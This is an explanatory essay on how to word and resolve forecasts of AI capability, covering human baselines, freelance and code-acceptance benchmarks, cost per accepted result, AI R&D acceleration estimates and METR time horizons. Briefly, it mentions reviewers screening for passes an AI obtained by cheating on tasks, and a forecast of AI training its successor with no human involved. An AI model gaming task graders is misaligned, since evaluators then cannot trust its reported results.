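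An AI system may be able to cause harm while well below human level, because a person can supply what the system lacks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, describes scenarios in which models let inexperienced people do dangerous things that used to require highly trained experts. A system that cannot do any laboratory work could still be dangerous if it gave a novice good enough advice.

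The claim that human level may not be enough is harder to assess because it depends on how human level is defined. A system that does exactly what one researcher does, at the same speed and price, adds the equivalent of one researcher. In practice, developers could probably run many copies of it quickly, which would matter more than matching one researcher. The claim still seems right for the economy. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects human-level AI to take a while to spread through society, and therefore to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years.

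The argument holds for most near-term questions about research and harm, but asking about the consequence directly has its own problems. AI progress depends on the supply of chips as well as on what AI systems can do. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore defines its levels by how much AI speeds up research labor, and leaves out how much that labor speeds up progress. This definition still uses human work as the unit, since the speedup is measured relative to it.

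Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a forecast that doesn't use human performance as a target or a unit of measurement. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he gives a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that the successor must be more powerful, that no human may be involved, and that Clark's figure for 2027 is 30%. This outcome is much easier to picture than a "human-level AI researcher", but the forecast still needs rules for how much more powerful the successor must be and whether someone who approves the budget counts as involved.

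### What speaks for keeping people in the question

Almost everyone has some idea of what "as good as a doctor" means, but most readers can't interpret a score of 60% on a medical test. Human performance also changes slowly, so it gives a steadier standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that if evaluators compare each new model only with other recent models, the standard can keep rising, and a worrying absolute level of ability can start to look normal.

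People are also the only known example of very general ability, so human faculties can suggest what to test. Burnell and colleagues list ten, including memory, attention, learning and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people that the system outperforms. This profile would show whether a system reasons very well but learns badly, which a single average could hide.

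One result Burnell and colleagues discuss is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. This is a stricter standard than "as good as an average adult" suggests. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is surely higher, but it must still be well below half. Burnell and colleagues also accept that some human faculties may not matter for AI, and that their tests can't replace trials on the work a system will do. Their profiles are therefore better suited to finding gaps in a system's abilities than to predicting when a consequence will occur.

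A forecast of whether AI will replace workers needs a human comparison, because employers compare the system with the people they would otherwise pay, including their wages and mistakes. But a threshold defined as the ability to do a job can be very hard to test. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

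### Can people and AI share one line?

Popular charts of AI progress often show "intelligence" as a single line that runs from animals through people to future AI. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* argues against them. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, although the model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. No person has that mixture of abilities, so the author concluded that people and AI can't be placed on the same one-dimensional scale.

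The example was weak. One commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 got the word count right. Another said the problem isn't specific to AI, since a chimpanzee could plan a route through the treetops better than an athlete could. The author replied that the boundary between what models can and can't do is much sharper than expected, whichever failures the next model fixes.

Whether a model ranks above a person on a single scale of intelligence depends on how the scale weights different tasks, and nothing about intelligence itself determines those weights. Suppose a model scores 90 for programming and 20 for ordering pizza, while a person scores 50 and 95. With equal weights, the person leads by 72.5 to 55. If programming counts for 80% of the total, the model leads by 76 to 59.

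But if a system beats people at every task, it scores higher than they do however the tasks are weighted. A commenter who accepted that AI is uneven used this to defend the charts. The commenter expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, which would make the line a reasonable picture of the broad trend. That seems right for a chart that covers a century. It doesn't help a short- or medium-term forecaster, because the line is least reliable during those five years, and they are the whole period of the forecast.

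### Rewording the question

A forecaster who starts with a vague question about human level can turn it into a usable one in six steps:

1. Write down the decision that the forecast will inform.
2. Imagine that people become better or worse at the task. Keep them as the target only if this would change the decision.
3. Choose tasks that are samples of the outcome itself. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the bar exam as a poor proxy for practicing law.
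4. Fix what the system receives, what it may spend, and how often it has to succeed.
5. Name the judge and the date.
6. Look for ways to satisfy the wording without achieving the outcome, and for real successes that the wording would reject.

Take "When will AI be a human-level programmer?" and suppose the person asking runs a company that maintains open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone can read and improve. The company wants to know how many of the problems its users report it could leave to AI. Better human programmers wouldn't change that number, so they can go from the target. One possible rewording, with invented thresholds, is:

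"By December 31, 2027, a publicly available AI system will fix at least 70% of 150 problems, drawn at random from those that users report to open-source projects after the system's release. For each problem, the system will receive only the code and the report, and may spend up to 20 hours and $50 working without human help or internet access. A problem counts as fixed if the project's maintainers would accept the system's first submission unchanged."

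The random draw matters because people often build tests from hard cases. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark of this kind, with 150 tasks and a separate score for the hardest 100. If a forecaster didn't specify which score to use, the forecast could be judged right or wrong depending on the choice. Using only problems reported after the system's release ensures that the system didn't see the solutions in training, and banning internet access prevents it from copying a fix published since.

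The 20-hour limit follows Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, which describes another software benchmark that runs each model five times per task and reports the average cost and time. The $50 limit should include the cost of failed work, since the company pays for that too.

Judging fixes with maintainers takes more time than running unit tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that maintainers designed the benchmark's tasks and criteria in advance, spending more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 150 tasks would take over 6,000 hours. That effort is worthwhile for a benchmark that will be used to grade many models, but for a single forecast it's probably easier to ask maintainers to judge the finished fixes.

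"At least 70%" could still describe either an average success rate or the share of problems the system fixes reliably. A system could fix the same 105 problems every time and never the other 45, or it could have a 70% chance of fixing each problem on any attempt. Both systems would average 70%, but the first would fix 70% of the problems in all five of five attempts, while the second would do so for only about 17% (0.7⁵). If the company wants to know in advance which problems it can safely hand over, it should ask for the share that the system fixes in all five attempts.

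The length of the tasks AI can complete can depend heavily on how reliably it must succeed. Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results were easy and cheap to check and the work needed few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted tasks that take people hours or days.

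The company can't use the reworded forecast to work out how many programmers it needs, because programmers also talk to users and decide what to build. A question about their jobs would still need the human comparison.

### Making Anthropic's "powerful AI" precise

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. There is no standard test of laureates' abilities to compare a system against, so this definition is little help in checking whether the prediction came true.

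Redwood Research replaced the comparison with three kinds of work that such a system should be able to automate:

- AI research and development, at a pace at least comparable to what human labor would achieve.
- Scientific research that people can do remotely, at most companies in most relevant fields, though not at all of them at once.
- The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, again without enough computing to do all of them at once.

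It then set a deadline, counting the prediction as false if AI systems clearly can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027. Anthropic had given no clear probability, using "we expect" in some statements and "could" in others, so Redwood assumed it meant about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was about 6%.

This is a great improvement, but the resolution criterion is still incomplete. It defines when the prediction has failed, without covering the case where systems can automate AI research but not most office jobs. It is also hard to find a suitable judge. Employees of AI companies should be able to tell whether AI has taken over their research, but outsiders might not know if a company kept its best system to itself. Progress in other fields could take longer to judge, because the systems would first need to learn a great deal about each company.

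An earlier prediction by Amodei shows how much such details matter. In early 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but the prediction didn't specify whose code. Fortune judged that it had largely come true at Anthropic, while Redwood Research thought the prediction had not come true. Redwood also noted that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of its usefulness, since Anthropic's employees reported speedups of only 20–40% when AI was already writing much of their code.

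The forecast date for "powerful AI" has since become less definite. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the trends linking computing power to ability continue for "only a year or two longer", which would mean between mid-2027 and mid-2028. It is best to treat this as a new forecast and still grade the old one.

### What a human baseline has to specify

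If the question still compares AI with people, the forecaster has to describe those people as carefully as the AI system. Published human baselines often lack this detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states how much time people had.

Two recent studies compare AI models with human experts in much more detail. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how well each directs AI experiments, and *ABC-Bench* (2026) compares models with biologists on tasks relevant to biosecurity.

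| What to fix | Jaffe and Sherburn | *ABC-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| People and expertise | 24 researchers with experience related to their task, at least two per task | Biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, including at least a year of laboratory biology and two of Python programming |
| Tools | The same AI coding assistant that the models used, but no AI help with designing or interpreting experiments | No AI help, checked with screenshots and by comparing answers with AI-written ones |
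| Time | Up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours by the clock, after 4–16 hours of background reading | Up to five hours per task |
| Pay | Payment for the background reading | $200 per finished task |
| Attempts that count | The best human attempt on each task | The average expert score |

The choice of people to compare against depends on the question. A representative sample of adults suits a question about general ability, but it would set a very low bar for a question about replacing virologists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks evaluators to report how they recruited people, how many took part, how uncertain the average is, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. The same details matter when human performance is used only as a unit of measurement, as when METR measures tasks by how long they take people.

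Time and pay affect how hard people try. If participants are rushed or bored, their scores will be too low, and AI will seem to reach human level earlier than it does. A comparison can also match one condition but not another. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and experts the same computing time, but a run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. With equal spending, the model might have done considerably better.

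Both studies banned AI help, which makes sense for measuring what experts know and can do on their own. But an employer's alternative to an AI system is a person who uses AI, so a forecast about jobs should use a baseline in which people have the tools they would have at work.

Evaluators need to decide how to count unfinished attempts before testing begins. Suppose ten people start a task, four finish within the time limit and three of those get it right. The human score is 75% if the evaluators count only finished attempts, and 30% if they count everyone who started. Taking the best attempt also raises the human score. If two experts each have an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of them succeeds 75% of the time. A forecast worded only as "better than experts" could resolve differently under each of these rules, even with the same people and the same AI system.

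## Forecasting finished work and its cost

A forecaster can avoid much of the work of describing a human baseline by counting results that somebody accepts, such as a floor plan a client would pay for or a bug fix that goes into a working program. The cost per accepted result then helps show whether anyone would want to use the system.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects from fields such as architecture, game design and audio production, most of them past work by freelancers. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects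 that pass.

People judge the work and also supply the target, which is the freelancer's version. But the target is one finished piece of work that the freelancer sold, so nobody has to recruit and test a group of experts.

The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, the increase from 2.5% to 41.3% is a rise from 6 accepted results to about 99.

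The ranking of the systems in 2025 meant very little, since the best one completed six projects and the worst completed two. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991 (1.2%), so it did better on cheap projects than on expensive ones. Anyone forecasting "the share of freelance work AI can do" has to specify whether they mean the share of projects or the share of money.

The choice of projects matters too. Mazeika and colleagues narrowed 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork to 23. They excluded projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting a long time to see whether the work succeeded. They accept that a system could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

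It's also unclear how consistent the judges will be as AI improves. They agreed 94.4% of the time in the 2025 tests, but two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. At an acceptance rate of 41%, random judges would agree only about half the time, so agreement at today's scores would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time. That might be sensible, but stricter judges could lower the score of a system that hadn't changed.

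### Why acceptance rates can jump

A client either accepts a piece of work or doesn't, so a system can improve a lot with little change in its acceptance rate, then start meeting the client's standard on many projects within a short time.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked judges to compare pairs of AI results and turned their choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a gain of 200 points multiplies a system's odds of matching the freelancer by about 3.2. If clients accepted 2.5% of a system's work and each new version gained 200 points, the acceptance rate would rise to 7.5%, then 20%, then 45%. These equal improvements in quality would raise acceptance by 5 percentage points, then 13, then 24. With further equal improvements, the increases would eventually shrink as the rate approached 100%.

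The actual rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months was very fast, but for this reason it isn't evidence that progress sped up during those months. In the 2025 tests, automation rates were only 0.8% to 2.5%, but newer models generally had higher Elo scores than older ones. The scores ranged from 411 to 509, with the freelancers fixed at 1,000. Someone who saw only the automation rates would have missed these signs of improvement.

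A single fault can also cause many projects to fail. About 18% of the AI results had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A new model that fixed one of these faults could pass on many more projects at once, although results often had more than one fault. The reasons for failure are therefore worth recording along with the failure rate.

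### Code that a maintainer would merge

Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge a change, or accept it into the official code, so it doesn't need a human score for comparison. According to Epoch AI, each change in version 1.1 has to pass tests that the model can't see and satisfy maintainers' written criteria. These cover whether the change breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's style.

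Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software company's blog post, reports that the best model scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks when the benchmark came out in June. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it. A forecaster can't draw a trend through these two scores, because they come from different versions of the benchmark and the first covers only the hardest tasks.

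Hyrax also concludes from the first score that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of changes. This overstates the rejection rate, since a maintainer who dislikes a detail can ask for a correction and then merge the change. A company that allows one round of corrections might find the same model considerably more useful than its score suggests.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Collections of unsolved problems have no human score for AI to match. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a public catalog of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects research questions whose answers a program can check. Forecasters count the problems that AI solves. An expert or a proof checker judges the solutions, and people are a reference point only when the forecast is about whether AI will solve a problem before they do.

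A model can't have memorized a solution that doesn't exist, which removes one of the main worries about ordinary benchmarks. But "unsolved" may only mean that whoever keeps the list doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of these problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but it isn't the same as solving the problems, so a resolution criterion should require that no earlier solution turns up within, say, six months.

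The counts are also small, so an apparent doubling may be due to chance. Suppose AI solves four problems on a list in one quarter and eight in the next. If the underlying rate were constant, at least eight of the twelve solutions would fall in the second quarter about 19% of the time. Real solutions are even less regular than this calculation assumes, because someone may try a new model on the whole list in the same week. The problems also vary widely in difficulty. The Navier–Stokes proof and the answer to an obscure question that only three people had ever attempted would each count as one solved problem.

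Failures usually go unreported, so reports of solved problems rarely include a success rate. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would suggest a much better chance of solving the next problem than ten from 20,000. As systems solve the easier problems, the remaining ones are harder, so the number solved can grow more slowly even while AI keeps improving.

METR staff took a broader approach in an August 2026 note, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, using public records of discoveries in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms to examine whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. This avoids choosing a list of problems, but the comparison still depends on human work, which set the rate of discovery before language models.

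### What an accepted result costs

The price of running a model is a poor guide to the price of finished work, because the user also pays for failures and for checking. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, and a share *p* of attempts are acceptable, the average cost of an accepted result is

(*a* + *c*) / *p*.

The judges in the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a result was acceptable. At an invented wage of $60 an hour, one check costs $11.40. The other figures in this comparison are also invented:

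| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one attempt | $1 | $10 |
| Share of attempts that are acceptable | 20% | 60% |
| Cost per accepted result, ignoring checking | $5 | $16.67 |
| Cost per accepted result, with checking | $62 | $35.67 |

The more expensive model costs ten times as much to run, but its good results cost much less once checking is included, because someone has to check five of the cheaper model's results to find one good one. The cheaper model would be the better choice only if a check cost less than $3.50, so it suits work that a program can check almost for free but not work that an expert has to read. The formula also assumes that checking catches every bad result. If some get through, the calculation should include the cost of the damage they cause.

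The cost of checking also helps explain why a low success rate can make a system worthless. Suppose a client would otherwise pay a freelancer $200, the median price in the index, and can't tell in advance which projects AI will get right. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first saves the client an average of $5 per project, which is less than the cost of the check, so it wouldn't be worth trying even if the model were free. At 41.3%, the average saving is $82.60 before paying for the model and the check. A real client would probably need longer than 11.4 minutes to check the work, since the judges had the freelancer's version to compare against.

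Mazeika and colleagues define "autoflation" as the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects. For each project, they take the cheaper of the freelancer's price and the cost of an AI result that passed. This is a reasonable way to track what AI makes possible, but it leaves out the cost of checking and failed attempts, so a buyer would save less than the measure implies.

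### Is AI getting cheaper?

Prices for AI models have fallen a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the analyst treats new models. The usual method, matched-model, tracks the price of each existing model from month to month. If a company keeps its old model at $10 and releases a far better one, also at $10, this method shows no change, although buyers get much more for their money.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compares this method with one that adjusts for quality. The study uses 21,024 list prices for text and code models, charged per token, and estimates each model's capability from its benchmark scores. It then fits the equation

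log(price) = α + β × capability + δ,

with a separate δ for each month. The change in δ from one month to the next is the price change for a model of constant capability.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, while the matched-model price fell by 0.07, or about 7%. The 95% interval for the quality-adjusted decline is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89. List prices rose slightly on average, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from better models.

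The first version of the study gave a faster decline, 0.73 log points a year rather than 0.10, because it included August 2026. Prices for that month came from live web pages, while all earlier prices came from archived pages. The median price hadn't changed among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, so Zhu concluded that the apparent fall came from the change of source, and removed August from the data.

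Even the corrected figure is a weak basis for a forecast. Two months in 2025 account for half of the decline, and the quality-adjusted price didn't fall from January to July 2026. The result also depends on the capability scale. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the distances between them changed enough to shrink the estimated decline to 0.34.

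None of this shows what happened to the cost of a finished task, since a better model may use more tokens. Zhu multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model needs for a standard set of tasks and got three estimates: a rise of 0.31 log points a year, a rise of 0.79, and a fall of 0.48. All three intervals include zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the first version's finding on cost per task. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the cost of finished work is falling or has stopped falling.

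Other researchers find much faster declines by tracking the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cost falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Zhu cites a later estimate of about thirteen, from Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought*. In an example from Epoch AI, scoring roughly 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Token use fell by a factor of about nine, but the newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three.

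These studies estimate the current cost of a level of ability that AI has already reached, which is often what a forecaster wants to know. Epoch AI imagines that copying the web interface of a complicated economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the price fell by a factor of five to ten each year, the job would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later. But METR (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a score isn't finite for a model that can't reach it, so this method can't predict when an AI will first succeed. Gundlach and colleagues add that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

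Cuts in model prices also matter less when checking is expensive. If the price of the more expensive model in the example above fell from $10 to $1, its cost per accepted result would fall by only 42%, from $35.67 to $20.67.

### Research done by AI inside the laboratories

AI companies can measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three figures for companies to publish. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's own figure. The writer Benjamin Todd has extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027.

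The company judges its own work, and the measure uses human performance as neither a target nor a unit. It shows who did the work, not how much more got done. Suppose researchers complete 100 projects a year, and AI then adds 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. AI's share is now 26%, although the researchers are no faster than before. AI's share can also be low even though researchers are faster, if AI leads few projects but saves people weeks on each of the others.

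Counts of output have similar problems. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold rise in merged code overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's May survey, technical workers reported working three times as fast but a smaller gain in the value of their work. Success rates on set tasks are easier to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. But outsiders can't inspect those tasks or see how Anthropic graded them.

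METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

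The figure of 1.9 comes from an index of benchmark scores, so it isn't a count of finished research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

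Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose the redactions. This makes the assessment better evidence than a company's own statement, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

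A company's public and private statements can differ enough to change how a forecast resolves. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A forecast with a threshold of two could have resolved either way, depending on which document the judge read.

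Researchers would also have to work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because progress also comes from more computing power. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and computing matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report working about twelve times as fast.

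That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because workers have misjudged their own speedups before and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, if labor mattered three times as much as computing, the range would fall from 4 to 9 to about 2.5 to 4.3.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anyone forecasting it should therefore name the document that will settle the question and decide in advance what happens if the company redacts the number or stops publishing it.

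## Measuring task difficulty in human working time

METR's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It accounts for the size of each task, whereas counts of finished work usually treat a ten-minute repair and a month-long project as one result each. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the metric because individual benchmarks saturate quickly and make it hard to compare models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. GPT-2 would probably score zero on a test hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7.

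### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a METR post on the statistics describe the procedure:

1. Time skilled people on each task. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.
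2. Take the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task, since √(1 × 4) = 2.
3. Run the AI on every task, usually six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for passes that the AI got by cheating.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
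5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, the curve gives the probability of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*))).

The slope β measures how quickly the probability of success, *p*, falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is 50%.

If an AI has a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, a 20-hour task is two doublings longer than its horizon, so its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of 5 / 2^(ln 4 / 0.6), or almost exactly one hour. Someone who needs the AI to succeed four times out of five would therefore plan around one-hour tasks.

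METR estimates *h* and β separately for each AI. It also gives similar tasks less weight, so 16 variants of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with scoring errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

### What a five-hour horizon does not mean

The five hours refer to how long a person takes to do the task, not how long the AI works alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

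An AI's horizon also depends on the type of task, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever a person can do in five hours. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen. One of the original METR paper's main authors estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen is about two minutes.

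Even for software tasks, METR times people who have little or no previous knowledge of the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for years might need much less time.

A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, a system either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. The usual curve relating success to task length would have predicted about 60% if attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task with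 the same AI is therefore less likely to help than a 50% success rate suggests.

People also fail at these tasks, and the 50% threshold doesn't account for how often. An alternative measure would compare the AI's success rate with that of people who attempt the same tasks, and report the longest tasks on which the AI is at least as reliable. Suppose 40% of skilled people who attempt eight-hour tasks succeed, and an AI succeeds 45% of the time. The AI's 50% horizon would be less than eight hours, but its horizon on the alternative measure would be at least eight hours.

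That measure makes human performance the target again, and it needs good data on human failures. METR's data may not be good enough, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The measure would also have no finite value for an AI that was more reliable than people at every task length.

### The same models on different tasks

METR released a new version of its task suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares results from the new suite with those from the original. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

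| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
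| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon of this version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. Progress also looked faster because the horizons of older models fell while those of newer models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and the doubling time depends partly on that mix.

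Both versions give a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both trends use the old estimates for those models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, also notes that the versions share 155 tasks and are therefore not independent replications.

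### How long do the longest tasks take people?

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. The other 26 lengths were estimates. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian count estimates for only 29% of tasks. Paying several experts to spend days on the same task is expensive, and for some tasks too few of them succeed.

METR checked its estimates on tasks that people had also completed under timed conditions. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of METR's best determination of the task's true length. A task listed at 12 hours could therefore easily take a typical expert 4 hours or 30. Measured times are also noisy, with about 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three.

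Because of this noise, tasks with the longest listed times are more likely than others to have times that are too long, just as the highest scorers on an exam are more likely to have been lucky. This probably makes the estimated horizons of the best models too high.

The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, which became a problem in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the data included 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because there were so few tasks that the model always failed, METR couldn't determine precisely the task length at which its success rate fell below 50%. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

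Reasonable changes to the analysis move that estimate a long way, as METR's statistical post shows:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 12.0 hours |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 hours |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Using only tasks that METR keeps private | 7.2 hours |
| Using only private tasks and correcting for noise | 5.3 hours |

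Surprisingly, giving a model credit for more solved tasks can lower its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon to nine hours but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

The correction for noise is very uncertain, and METR says it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The fall when only private tasks are counted comes almost entirely from leaving out a few public tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the difference just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

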